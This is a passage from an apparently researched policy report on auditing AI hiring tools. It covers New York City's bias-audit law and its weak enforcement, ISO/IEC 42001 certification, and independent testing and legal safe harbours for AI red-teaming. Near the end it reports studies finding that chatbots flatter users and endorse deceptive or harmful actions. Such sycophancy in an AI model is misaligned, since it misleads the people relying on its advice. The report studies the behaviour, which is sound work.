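The audits that employers did publish had suspiciously good results. American regulators commonly treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, and only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below it. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, and perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8, though they could not find out why.

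A lawyer might well advise an employer not to publish a bad audit. Publishing it could help applicants win a discrimination case or prompt a federal investigation, either of which could cost far more than the city's fine. Wright and colleagues cannot prove that this explains the good results, but their evidence is consistent with it. If they are right, companies still publish audits mainly when the results are good, which is the problem the law was meant to solve.

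A longer search found more audits, but the results were similar. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024. The search turned up 44 reports covering 116 audits, published by employers, developers and auditors. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one. The paper compares this with an industry finding that more than 98% of those companies use software to manage applications. The gap overstates the problem, since much of that software may fall outside the city's definition and some of the companies may not be hiring in New York.

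Their search also shows that the duty to publish audits has done little to help people compare them. The city has no central register of audits, so the researchers spent hundreds of hours looking for them. Some employers or auditors posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, so the earlier figures survive only if someone saved a copy. The team of six managed to assemble a usable dataset, but a job seeker would not have the time to do the same.

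### What the State Comptroller found

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, reported that DCWP's enforcement had been "ineffective" during the law's first two years. According to the summary of the findings in Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), the department relied mainly on complaints and received very few.

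One reason was that complaints were often misrouted. The Comptroller's staff called 311, the city's public hotline, posing as people with complaints about a hiring tool. DLA Piper reports that 75% of these test calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. The department had not tried to find out why complaints were so rare, so it had no good reason to take the low number as a sign that employers were complying.

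A working hotline would have solved only part of the problem, because DCWP asks people who complain to include the name and type of the tool. Someone who never received a notice is unlikely to know either, so failing to give any notice, the worst violation, is also the hardest to report.

The Comptroller's staff also re-examined 32 companies that DCWP had reviewed. DCWP had found one problem, while the staff found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how employers had posted the results. DCWP has not confirmed the potential violations, but the difference is too large to be explained by a few borderline cases. According to DLA Piper, the department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which was available to help.

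All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published an audit, so the department could not have used these reviews to find employers that used a covered tool and published nothing. To find those, it would have had to question companies that had given no sign of using such a tool.

Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller disagreed, saying that the law allows proactive enforcement but the department rarely used it. The Comptroller's view seems more convincing, since the department had reviewed those 32 companies without waiting for complaints.

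DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do much more than respond to complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to train staff, track complaints properly, consult the technology office, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of tools in its investigations. These changes would help it handle the cases it receives. It refused to take steps that would have brought it more cases: studying why complaints were so rare, setting up a process for finding violations that nobody had reported, and fully investigating the potential violations that the Comptroller had found.

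### A tougher agency in 2026

The department gave those answers before Sam Levine took over as commissioner in early 2026. Levine had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and law firms soon warned clients to expect a change. By April, Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) advised companies to reassess how they comply with the city's rules. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has since given the department more money, more staff and stronger technical capabilities, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). The department also has a new Research and Analytics Division. These resources weaken the argument that the city cannot afford to look for violations.

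It is less clear how much of this effort will go into hiring tools. WilmerHale lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early interests and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. However, the proposed rules it describes concern hidden fees and AI chatbots, and the department has also supported a ban on personalised pricing. In August, the Washington Legal Foundation still described tighter enforcement of Local Law 144 as possible if the department carried out the Comptroller's recommendations.

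Levine has emphasised enforcing the city's existing laws (The Chief, *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, October 2026). The Council was also introducing further AI legislation (Gioino, *New York City writes bill to rein in AI*, September 2026). *Local Law 25* (New York City Council, 2026) orders a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect the city's own employees, but it leaves private employers' duties under Local Law 144 unchanged.

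The most visible part of the system for the public is DCWP's web page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. It says that people can report a missing audit, summary or notice, and links to an online complaint form. It still says that enforcement "will begin" in July 2023.

### Other ways to write the duty

Some American states regulate hiring tools without requiring audits. Since January 2026, Illinois has made it a civil rights violation for an employer to use AI that has a discriminatory effect on employment decisions, or to use AI in those decisions without telling employees. The state planned detailed rules on the form of the notice but had postponed them by June. Illinois prohibits discriminatory effects, whereas New York City's law only requires employers to measure and publish them. However, applicants in Illinois still need evidence that discrimination occurred, and employers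 there don't have to publish any.

Connecticut's legislators drew on New York's law but left out the audits. From October 2027, employers there must tell applicants that they use such a tool, what it is for, what personal data it analyses and what its trade name is. The trade name is a useful addition because it would let an applicant find out whether others had complained about the same product. According to the Washington Legal Foundation, courts may also consider an employer's testing for bias in discrimination cases. This gives employers a reason to test and keep good records, but no reason to show anyone the results before a dispute.

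A separate Illinois law passed in 2026, SB 315, requires yearly third-party audits of the companies that develop the most advanced AI models, chiefly on how they handle catastrophic risks. Unlike New York's law, it puts the duty on developers. But a job applicant would learn almost nothing from such an audit, because it examines the company that developed the model, not the software the retailer bought.

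The European Union's AI Act demands more of hiring tools than New York's law does, but its checks are less independent. It classes hiring tools as high-risk and sets requirements for their data, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. For most high-risk systems, though, the provider, usually the developer, assesses the system itself and declares that it complies, which is known internationally as a first-party check. Outside organisations, called notified bodies, examine only a few types of system, such as some that identify people from their faces or other physical features, and AI in products like medical devices that already need outside approval. The EU has postponed these requirements until December 2027 for hiring tools and other listed uses, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It is therefore too early to tell whether Europe's approach works better than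 New York's.

### Whether the fault lies in the duty or in the law

Opponents of compulsory audits can point out that more than three years after New York began enforcing its law, the public evidence does not show whether it has reduced discrimination in hiring, increased it or made no difference. The causes of this uncertainty are also likely to recur elsewhere. Every audit law must define the tools it covers, and companies will try to narrow that definition. Gerchick and colleagues cite research finding that industry lobbying shaped New York's definition and helped to keep age and disability out of the audits. Many agencies will be short of technical staff. Wherever a bad audit can become evidence in court, employers will have a reason to avoid publishing one.

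The more favourable reading is that New York tested a badly designed law with very little enforcement. Gerchick and colleagues take this view, and offer ten recommendations for future laws rather than opposing them. They want a central repository, standard formats and permanent copies of old audits, all of which would cost little compared with the audits. A law could also require every employer that uses software to score applicants to say so, and to explain in writing why it thinks a tool is exempt. That would do much to solve the problem of null compliance, because a regulator would know whom to question and could penalise false statements.

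The evidence supports the second reading better. The department missed most of the potential problems in documents that employers had already published, which is a failure of enforcement and not an inherent limit of audits. Even this weak law has also made more results public than Singapore's voluntary Sandbox, where normally only the tester and its client see them. By late 2024 researchers could read 116 audits from New York, each with figures for at least some groups. The Sandbox tests were often broader, so this is not a comparison of quality. But the legal duty was mainly meant to get results published, and to a limited extent it did.

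Better drafting would not remove the incentive to hide bad results. A city could raise its fines until withholding an audit cost more than a lawsuit, though employers would fight that, and some would drop the tools or find a way to fall outside the law's definition. It could also ask state or federal lawmakers to bar published audits as evidence against the employers that published them. Employers would then have much less to fear from publishing bad results, but a rejected applicant would lose what might be the only proof that the tool was biased.

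## The case for internal assessment and certified management systems

Many software companies accept that someone should check AI systems that make important decisions about people, but want to do most of the checking themselves. Under this approach, the law could still require a company to look for possible harm and record what it finds. Outsiders would certify that the company's procedures are sound, or help where its own staff lack the skills.

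Companies have made this case in California in response to several bills. AB 1405, which became law in September 2026 according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register of AI auditors. SB 813 proposed state approval for organisations that verify AI systems. Neither requires companies to hire an auditor, but a third bill, AB 1018, proposed requiring many developers to do so. Critics of the register saw AB 1405 and AB 1018 as a package. The main opponents were the California Chamber of Commerce and the Business Software Alliance, a trade association whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Workday, which is facing a lawsuit over its hiring software.

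### The industry's objections

The developer of a hiring tool knows what data it used, which fixes its engineers tried and abandoned, and what customers have complained about. An outside auditor has to learn all this in a few weeks, largely from the developer's staff. The Frontier Model Forum similarly says that, for the most advanced models, outside assessments can complement the work of internal teams but not replace it, because those teams know their systems deeply.

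External auditors also have no agreed way to audit AI systems. The Business Software Alliance's *Assembly Bill 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), a letter to legislators, says that AI auditing lacks comprehensive standards, a strong framework for auditors' professional conduct, and enough resources. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports a warning from the Chamber and its allies that costly, inconsistent audits could damage trust in both AI and auditing. Outside the software industry, the state's Board of Accountancy also expected inconsistencies in who performed the audits, how they did it and what they charged.

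Official approval could make this worse by lending credibility to weak auditors. Under SB 813, officials had to consider an applicant's expertise and ability to manage conflicts of interest. But the Business Software Alliance's *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) points out that the bill required no minimum experience, no accreditation and no independent validation of the applicant's methods. This criticism is fair, but it supports stricter criteria as much as it supports dropping the scheme.

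Outside audits can also expose confidential information. To repeat a developer's tests, an auditor may need its prompts, code and data, which for a hiring tool could include thousands of people's work histories. Each copy sent outside the company is another that someone could steal or leak. The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to receive only the information they need, and only after showing that they can protect it. It concedes that assessors may be unable to replicate tests fully if doing so would expose trade secrets. However, accountants routinely examine confidential records, so the risk is a better reason to control auditors' access than to refuse it.

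Finally, different rules in each state would multiply the cost of audits, as would different tests in each country. A large company could spread that cost over more customers than a small one could. The Business Software Alliance would prefer a single national law, and wants governments to support international standards instead of writing their own. Neither of its letters includes an estimate of what an audit would cost, so the burden is hard to judge.

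The association kept opposing SB 813 even after legislators made clear that audits would be voluntary. Under the bill, an audit done to a recognised standard would be relevant in a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system. The Business Software Alliance argues that companies would then buy audits defensively, and wants the law to say that the lack of an audit cannot by itself establish negligence. The prediction is plausible, but voluntary testing always depends on some pressure of this kind, as it does in Singapore.

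### What companies offer instead

The Business Software Alliance supports a legal duty on companies that develop or deploy AI for high-risk uses to run risk management programmes and carry out impact assessments. Risk management programmes are repeatable procedures for finding and reducing risks throughout a system's life. In an impact assessment, a company works out how a system could affect people and what to do about it. The developer of the hiring tool might examine whether it marks people down for career breaks, while the retailer might examine what happens to applicants whose names recruiters never reach.

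This could cover much more than New York's yearly calculation of impact ratios, including privacy, reliability and decisions made before launch. But the company would be judging its own work, and neither letter proposes publishing the results. The association calls these tools "proven" because companies already use them widely in fields such as privacy, but wide use does not show that they prevent harm.

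There is still a role for outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum describes three ways in which they can add value:

- **Confirmation.** They repeat the developer's tests, review its methods or check whether its conclusions follow from the evidence.
- **Robustness.** They test the developer's safety claims with methods of their own, or try to break the safeguards.
- **Supplementation.** They bring expertise or extra staff that the developer lacks.

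The Forum writes about severe risks, such as models that could help someone make biological weapons, but the same distinctions apply to a hiring tool. An outsider could recalculate the developer's impact ratios, test the tool on a new set of résumés, or advise on disability discrimination. The Forum considers outside assessment most useful when a model is close to a dangerous level of capability, when the developer is trying a new safeguard, or when the subject is highly specialised or classified.

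The Forum's own account also shows why internal testing needs a check. According to the Forum, repeating a developer's tests often reveals subtle but important problems, including mistakes in the original test, biased scoring, and results that change with small variations in the prompt. Insiders can make these mistakes even when they know the system well. Yet under the Forum's approach, the developer decides when to bring in outsiders and how deeply they may look, so a developer that is wrongly confident in its own tests may never bring them in.

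### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Certification offers a more regular outside check. ISO/IEC (2023) define a management system as the connected parts of an organisation that set its policies and objectives, and the processes for achieving them. Their standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, requires an organisation to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and impacts, monitor results, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. It applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI, so both the developer and the retailer could seek a certificate.

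The organisation decides which of its activities the management system covers and sets its own objectives for AI. The standard lists controls, or measures for managing risk, but the organisation can leave some out if it records its reasons.

Supporters argue that good management prevents faults that a test of the model would miss. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding ISO 42001* attributes many AI failures to organisational weaknesses such as unclear accountability and a lack of monitoring. A bias test covers one version of the hiring tool. A well-run developer also has someone responsible for testing the next version, and a procedure for withdrawing it if the results are bad.

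A certifier carries out the first audit in two stages. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, stage one covers the management system's documents and design, and stage two examines how well it works in practice. At the hiring tool's developer, the auditor might first read the procedure for handling bias complaints and then check whether staff followed it for several complaints, neither of which requires running the tool.

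Stage two usually takes one to three weeks, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework*. The certifier issues a three-year certificate once the organisation has corrected any failures to meet the standard. In the second and third years, the certifier returns for a shorter surveillance audit, which focuses on operation, performance evaluation and improvement, and rechecks only a sample of the controls. Renewing the certificate then requires a full audit.

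The certificate shows that the organisation's management system meets the standard, not that any particular application is accurate or fair. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* says that a new organisation may be able to get certified before it is fully operational, provided it can show that it has suitable policies, procedures and governance. Such an organisation might not have any results to examine.

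### How a certified company's product can fail some users

Suppose the developer of the hiring tool adds telephone interviews. Software transcribes each applicant's answers, and the language model scores the transcripts. The developer sets a target of 10% or less for the average word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken.

The software gets 7% of words wrong for nine-tenths of applicants, but 25% wrong for the other tenth, who speak with an accent that was rare in its training data. The average error rate is 0.9 × 7% + 0.1 × 25% = 8.8%, so the developer meets its target. Managers review this average every month and the certifier finds their records in order, even though the model scores one applicant in ten on answers with a quarter of the words wrong.

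A good auditor might notice the problem. ISO/IEC define an impact assessment as covering effects on groups as well as individuals, so the auditor could ask whether the developer had considered accents. But the developer could reply that it had found the gap, judged it acceptable for now and scheduled work on it. The standard sets no maximum error rate for any group, so the developer could well keep its certificate.

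Amazon's case shows how much the two kinds of evidence can differ. Patil's *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023* reports that the company's cloud business obtained a certificate in November 2024 covering four services, including Amazon Transcribe, which turns speech into text. The certifier completed its first surveillance audit a year later and had no findings.

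*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2022 test of Transcribe and three competitors on recordings of people from the Pacific Northwest reading word lists. Transcribe's error rate was 7% for White speakers, 9% for African American speakers, 12% for speakers from the Yakama, a Native American people, and 13% for Mexican American speakers. It made fewer errors than its competitors for every group, but almost twice as many for Mexican American speakers as for White speakers. These figures are rough because each group had only four speakers.

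Researchers found a wider gap in recordings of real conversations between home healthcare patients and nurses. *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era* reports that Transcribe's median error rate was 50% for Black patients and 33% for White patients. *Beyond Time Saved* adds that all four systems in the study did significantly worse for Black patients. The gaps were largest for emotional and social language, which nurses use to assess how a patient is doing.

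These results don't show how well Transcribe worked after Amazon obtained its certificate, because Scott and colleagues ran their tests two years earlier and Amazon may have improved the service since. The certificate doesn't show this either. A hospital that wants to know whether the gap remains would have to test the current version on recordings of patients like its own.

### A procedure that examines both process and outcomes

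Kim and colleagues designed their third-party procedure to cover both an organisation's methods and the results of those methods. A table of responsibilities shows who should be involved at each stage, from the decision to use AI to monitoring. The assessor uses the table to choose questions from an interview guide, and also collects data, code and documents. A scoring guide describes four levels of practice, from "lagging" to "industry-leading", and a template sets out the final report and its recommendations.

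The assessor grades process and outcome separately. For example, one part of the scoring guide covers whether an AI system suits the organisation's work. The hiring tool's developer could get a high grade for process on that part because it carefully studied how recruiters choose candidates, but a low grade for outcome because recruiters did better without the tool.

The researchers tried the procedure on both systems. They interviewed four people about the document-tagging tool, which the firm had already abandoned, and seven about the housing tool, which the agency was still testing. They also gave six experts a ten-minute presentation of the procedure and asked what they thought.

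The interviews revealed problems that an accuracy test would have missed. Business leaders had pushed for the tagging tool partly to show that they were doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it would work. The team had not properly consulted its intended users, and a designer described the work as "building something that no one was asking for". One user of the housing tool wanted to know how it affected people in practice but had no way to find out.

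These findings support the industry's argument that poor management causes failures, but they weaken its claim that insiders know a system best. Three successive teams had worked on the housing tool, and people on both projects had joined late or struggled to remember early decisions. An outside assessor may have to piece together a history that no single employee knows.

Most of the experts found the procedure comprehensive and thought experienced assessors could learn it easily. One thought it too general, and another less suitable for general-purpose AI. Three warned that assessors might make mistakes because of differences in skill or judgement. A housing worker doubted that people in need of housing would understand the interview questions. A lawyer at a car company could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance, since internal teams usually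 knew the business and the system better.

The trials tested the questions about process but not the assessment of outcomes, which is the most important part, because Kim and colleagues didn't collect either system's data, performance figures or documentation. They interviewed nobody from the communities the systems affected, and the experts had not used the procedure themselves. PwC, which sells AI testing, sponsors the university centre that helped fund the research.

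The researchers explain that outsiders often struggle to get evidence of outcomes unless the law requires companies to provide it. This is a problem for the industry's approach, because assessors who depend on a company's cooperation may see only its procedures. Kim and colleagues also assume that good processes lead to better systems, and say that proving this would take long studies across many fields. ISO/IEC 42001 rests on much the same assumption.

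### Whether audits should wait for standards

The Business Software Alliance wants policymakers to decide which uses of AI need outside verification before setting up a system for approving verifiers. It argues that moving too early could favour particular methods before anyone knows whether they are the best. New York's law is a good example of this danger, because it fixed the minimum content of a bias audit in 2021 and left out age and disability.

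Supporters of audits reply that standards develop through use. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) quotes a 2024 report in which the federal National Telecommunications and Information Administration observed that people were already doing audits while others wrote the technical standards. The agency recommended that auditors disclose their methods in the meantime, so that others could judge them and standardise the best. Oakland Privacy, which supported the bill, expected the new demand to draw people into auditing.

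The evidence mostly favours this reply. Lam and colleagues worked out detailed audit criteria for New York's law, and Singapore's IMDA based its Starter Kit partly on a pilot in which firms tested real applications. The industry's preferred certificate, ISO/IEC 42001, developed in the same way. Amazon obtained it in 2024, but ISO/IEC 42006, which sets specific rules for the organisations that issue it, dates from 2025. Until then certifiers relied on more general rules. If certification could begin before its own standards were complete, other kinds of audit could too.

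But practice won't produce good standards if auditors keep their methods and results private. Even in New York, where employers must publish a summary, Gerchick and colleagues were still calling for a standard format after more than a year of enforcement. A law that requires audits before the standards are ready should also require auditors to publish their methods and let regulators update the rules as they learn which methods work.

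The industry could specify how complete the standards would have to be before audits could begin. The Business Software Alliance did not do so in its 2025 letter, where it doubted that auditing would be mature enough by 2027, or in its 2026 letter, where it still called state approval of auditors premature. California's register doesn't have to open until January 2029, which gives auditors and standards bodies more than two years to fill the gaps the association has identified.

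## The case for scrutiny the company does not commission

A developer that applies for a certificate or hires an auditor usually helps decide what the outsider examines. Some researchers, journalists and civil society groups see this as a basic flaw, because outsiders working under such an arrangement tend to focus on the questions the company wants answered. They want people with no such arrangement to choose the questions and publish whatever they find.

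In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argue that a generative AI developer's safety team may be too small or too uniform to represent everyone who uses its products, and that outside experts have a conflict of interest if the developer picks them. They quote a 2023 statement by the Ada Lovelace Institute and about a dozen other groups: "Companies cannot be allowed to assign and mark their own homework." Bogen adds that companies testing themselves may choose the methods most likely to make them look good and may play down bad results.

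### How a pass can mislead

Bogen compares two outside audits of hiring products. HireVue, which sells assessments based on video interviews, hired the auditing firm ORCAA. Readers had to accept a legal agreement to see the report, which did not state how much influence HireVue had over the wording. Another company, pymetrics, worked with academic researchers who published their contract, protocol and budget. The company could not edit their findings except to protect proprietary information. The second audit deserves more trust, but it covered only one assessment and used preset measures of bias, so applicants could not learn much from it about unfairness that those measures did not capture.

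An accurate audit can therefore leave a false impression. Suppose an auditor confirms that the retailer's hiring tool selects men and women at similar rates. The developer advertises the tool as "independently audited for bias", although nobody has checked whether it marks down people with disabilities. Retailers who read the advertisement may trust the tool more than they would have without the audit.

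*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), which examines audits of software for interpreting DNA evidence, calls this "audit washing". It can happen even when auditors are honest, because they can comply with a loosely written standard and still miss what its creators wanted them to find. The paper gives New York's Local Law 144 as an example. It is hard to know how often a passed audit misleads people, because companies keep many audits private and outsiders cannot compare them with how the systems later behaved.

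### Methods open to outsiders

One of the oldest methods comes from tests of housing discrimination, in which people of different races ask about the same home. A group investigating the retailer could similarly submit pairs of invented job applications under different names. If it sent enough pairs, a consistent difference in interview invitations would be hard to explain by chance.

Some systems also adapt to the user's history or location. To study them, researchers can create accounts with different histories, ask the same questions from each and compare the answers. This lets them control the conditions, but an invented user may behave differently from a real one. Real users can instead donate records of what a system showed them. These records reflect ordinary use, but the volunteers may not be typical, and researchers have to protect their privacy.

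Public-records requests can produce data on real decisions, but mainly when a public body uses the system. Almost anyone with access to a model can run a public benchmark, and other people can repeat the test. However, the developer may have trained the model on the benchmark's questions, and the model's result may be a poor guide to how a retailer's application built on it performs.

### Gender Shades and its follow-up

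In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, a test of commercial software that classified faces in photographs as male or female. Existing test collections contained mostly lighter-skinned faces, so Buolamwini and Gebru built their own from photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. They sorted the faces by sex and skin shade and ran them through products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++.

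The products were right about 88% to 94% of the time overall, but their accuracy differed greatly between groups. In 2019 a follow-up by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini, *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test on newer versions and added two companies that the first study had not named.

| Company | Error rate for lighter-skinned men, 2018 study | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2018 study | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2019 follow-up |
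|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | not tested | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies in the first study had improved by the follow-up, and they did better for darker-skinned women than the two companies tested for the first time. This suggests that public criticism pushed them to act, though they might have improved anyway. The follow-up also used the same photographs, so it could overstate the improvement if the companies had tuned their software to that kind of picture.

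*Gender Shades* was a narrow test, with one task and one measure, so critics of commissioned audits can't object to narrowness alone. Buolamwini and Gebru chose a question the companies had not answered publicly, and the companies could not stop them from publishing the result.

### ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS

COMPAS software scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to commit another crime. American courts have used such scores in decisions about bail and sentencing. In 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an analysis of COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. Its reporters obtained the scores of people arrested in 2013 and 2014 through a public-records request, then checked court records to see which of more than 7,000 defendants faced new charges within two years.

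Among defendants who faced no new charges, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black people and 23% of White people as medium or high risk. Among those who did face new charges, it had rated 28% of Black people and 48% of White people as low risk.

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that its scores meant about the same thing for Black and White defendants. Among those rated medium or high risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of White defendants later faced new charges. ProPublica and Northpointe were using conflicting definitions of fairness, so both sets of figures could be correct. New charges are also an imperfect measure of crime, because they depend partly on whom the police arrest.

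The investigation still had practical consequences. That July, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges keep considering COMPAS scores but required written warnings about the scores' limits and about the questions studies had raised over the treatment of minority defendants.

ProPublica did not need Northpointe's formula because public records contained both the predictions and what happened afterwards. But no public record shows the scores of the retailer's applicants, or which of the people it rejected would have done the job well.

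### Testing chatbots as patients use them

Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Black Box*, tried to find out whether chatbots give different health advice to different people. They invented users who varied in location, browsing context, beliefs and social circumstances, and turned established questionnaires, such as one on attitudes to vaccination, into multi-turn conversations.

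The researchers wanted to detect sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user when it should correct them. Factual questions produced stable answers, and the problem appeared only over longer conversations. A tester who asked once whether vaccines were safe could therefore miss how the chatbot responded to a parent who kept seeking approval for refusing a vaccine.

The team could not complete a reliable evaluation, so the paper reports obstacles instead of failure rates. The chatbots' websites did not disclose which information about a user affected the answers, and the researchers could not always reset a session. If two invented patients got different advice, the cause might have been their stated beliefs, their location, an earlier conversation or chance. The models also changed without a traceable version number, so another team could not be sure it was testing the same product.

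Other outside researchers have got results by asking a narrower question. Gorijavolu and colleagues describe a 2026 study in Science by Myra Cheng and colleagues, who found that leading models endorsed users' actions more often than human reviewers did, even when those actions involved deception or harm. In three experiments, a single sycophantic exchange made people more convinced they were right and less willing to repair a conflict. It also made them trust the model more, so users' satisfaction is a poor guide to the quality of the advice.

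### What stands in the way

Many companies' terms of service forbid behaviour that testers need to try. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the November 2025 terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI. All five banned "platform abuse", a category that often includes getting round a model's safeguards. Some also restricted impersonation, which could cause trouble for researchers who use invented people. OpenAI's terms allowed national security uses after a company review, but Davidson and colleagues found no direct way to request one.

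A company can enforce its terms by closing a tester's account. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended, without warning or explanation, an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing work. Lost subscriptions can cost hundreds of dollars. According to Longpre and colleagues, some researchers respond by choosing less sensitive topics or sharing their findings only with close contacts. This evidence comes from informal conversations among people who do such research, so it cannot show how common the problem is, and it leaves out anyone who was too worried to start.

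Researchers who run large-scale tests through a chatbot's website face limits on the number of requests and software that blocks automated visitors. They can often avoid both obstacles by using an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another. But Gorijavolu and colleagues warn that an API may leave out the memory, location data and safety filters that affect what ordinary users see.

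Legal threats are another obstacle. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) notes that researchers who collected data directly from users have sometimes faced such threats. In one case, New York University researchers asked volunteers to install a browser extension that recorded the political adverts Facebook showed them. Facebook told the researchers to stop in 2020 and disabled their accounts in 2021.

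In the United States, companies could try to use two laws against outside researchers: the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers access to computers without authorisation, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts bypassing digital locks on copyrighted works. The risk of prosecution for merely breaching a website's terms has shrunk. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a case about research that involved fictitious accounts on job websites, a federal judge ruled that breaking a consumer website's terms was not in itself a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A company can still close an account or sue for breach of contract.

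In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators in their laboratories, with privileges like those of employees. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports continuing doubts about the field's independence. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) objects that the companies still control the terms and the work depends on their goodwill. Embedded evaluators may see far more than a journalist could, but their access doesn't help outsiders the company has not invited.

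### Protection for good-faith testing

Longpre and colleagues propose that AI companies make two commitments, which they call safe harbours. Under the legal one, a company would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. Under the technical one, it would try not to penalise their accounts, and would let them appeal and reinstate any account it had suspended by mistake. Researchers would have to protect users' privacy and usually keep a flaw confidential for an agreed period, often 90 days.

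Someone has to decide who counts as a researcher, since a criminal could also claim to be testing. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or nonprofits approve people in advance, or that an independent reviewer consider suspensions afterwards. They insist that the company should not be the sole judge of good faith, as it was under Meta's and Anthropic's policies in 2024, and this matters most when the findings are embarrassing. A company's promise still could not protect researchers from criminal charges or from claims by other people.

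Adoption has been partial:

- OpenAI extended its protection for security researchers to "academic model safety research" after seeing a draft of the 2024 proposal, though Longpre and colleagues found the scope unclear. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) still found no major developer of foundation models with comprehensive protection.
- HackerOne (2026), a company whose customers use its platform to receive reports of security flaws, launched a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. Companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action over good-faith tests and to make limited exceptions to their terms. The announcement named no adopters, and the protection covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls.
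- The US Justice Department has had a policy since 2022 of not prosecuting good-faith security research. HackerOne's Ilona Cohen told CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that this does not necessarily cover all AI research. A test for bias, for example, may not count as security research.
- The US Copyright Office refused in 2024 to exempt research on AI bias from section 1201. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) explains that the Office traced the problem to companies' terms and safety rules, which an exemption would not change. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomed its clarification that the research techniques do not violate section 1201. The U.S. Copyright Office (2026) opened its next round of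 exemptions in June.

State laws on advanced AI have not filled the gap. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) reviewed ten bills, four of which had become law in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. None of the ten creates an offence for researchers, but none has a safe harbour for people who use an advanced model in authorised security work, which is a different activity from testing the model itself.

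The European Union's Digital Services Act provides for yearly independent audits of large online platforms and for researchers' access to their data, according to *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024). But in January 2026 Davidson and colleagues thought it unclear whether the Act covered language models. They propose a standard "Research Use" addition to companies' terms that would permit genuine research with ethical oversight.

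### Where to report a flaw

Researchers also need somewhere to send what they find. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports on a workshop where Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, described his process for reporting flaws as little more than writing a paper and posting it online. Conventional software security has established rules about whom to tell and when, but a flaw in one AI model may affect every company that has built a product on it.

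Suppose a researcher finds that a language model gives lower scores to résumés that mention a women's college. The researcher could tell the model's developer, the company that built the hiring tool, or the retailers using it, but might not know who most of them are. At the workshop, Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, presented a shared procedure called coordinated flaw disclosure. It would combine fuller documentation of models with automated checks of reported flaws and a process for settling disputes over what counts as a flaw. Disputes are likely because a developer may accept a difference between groups that the researcher calls bias.

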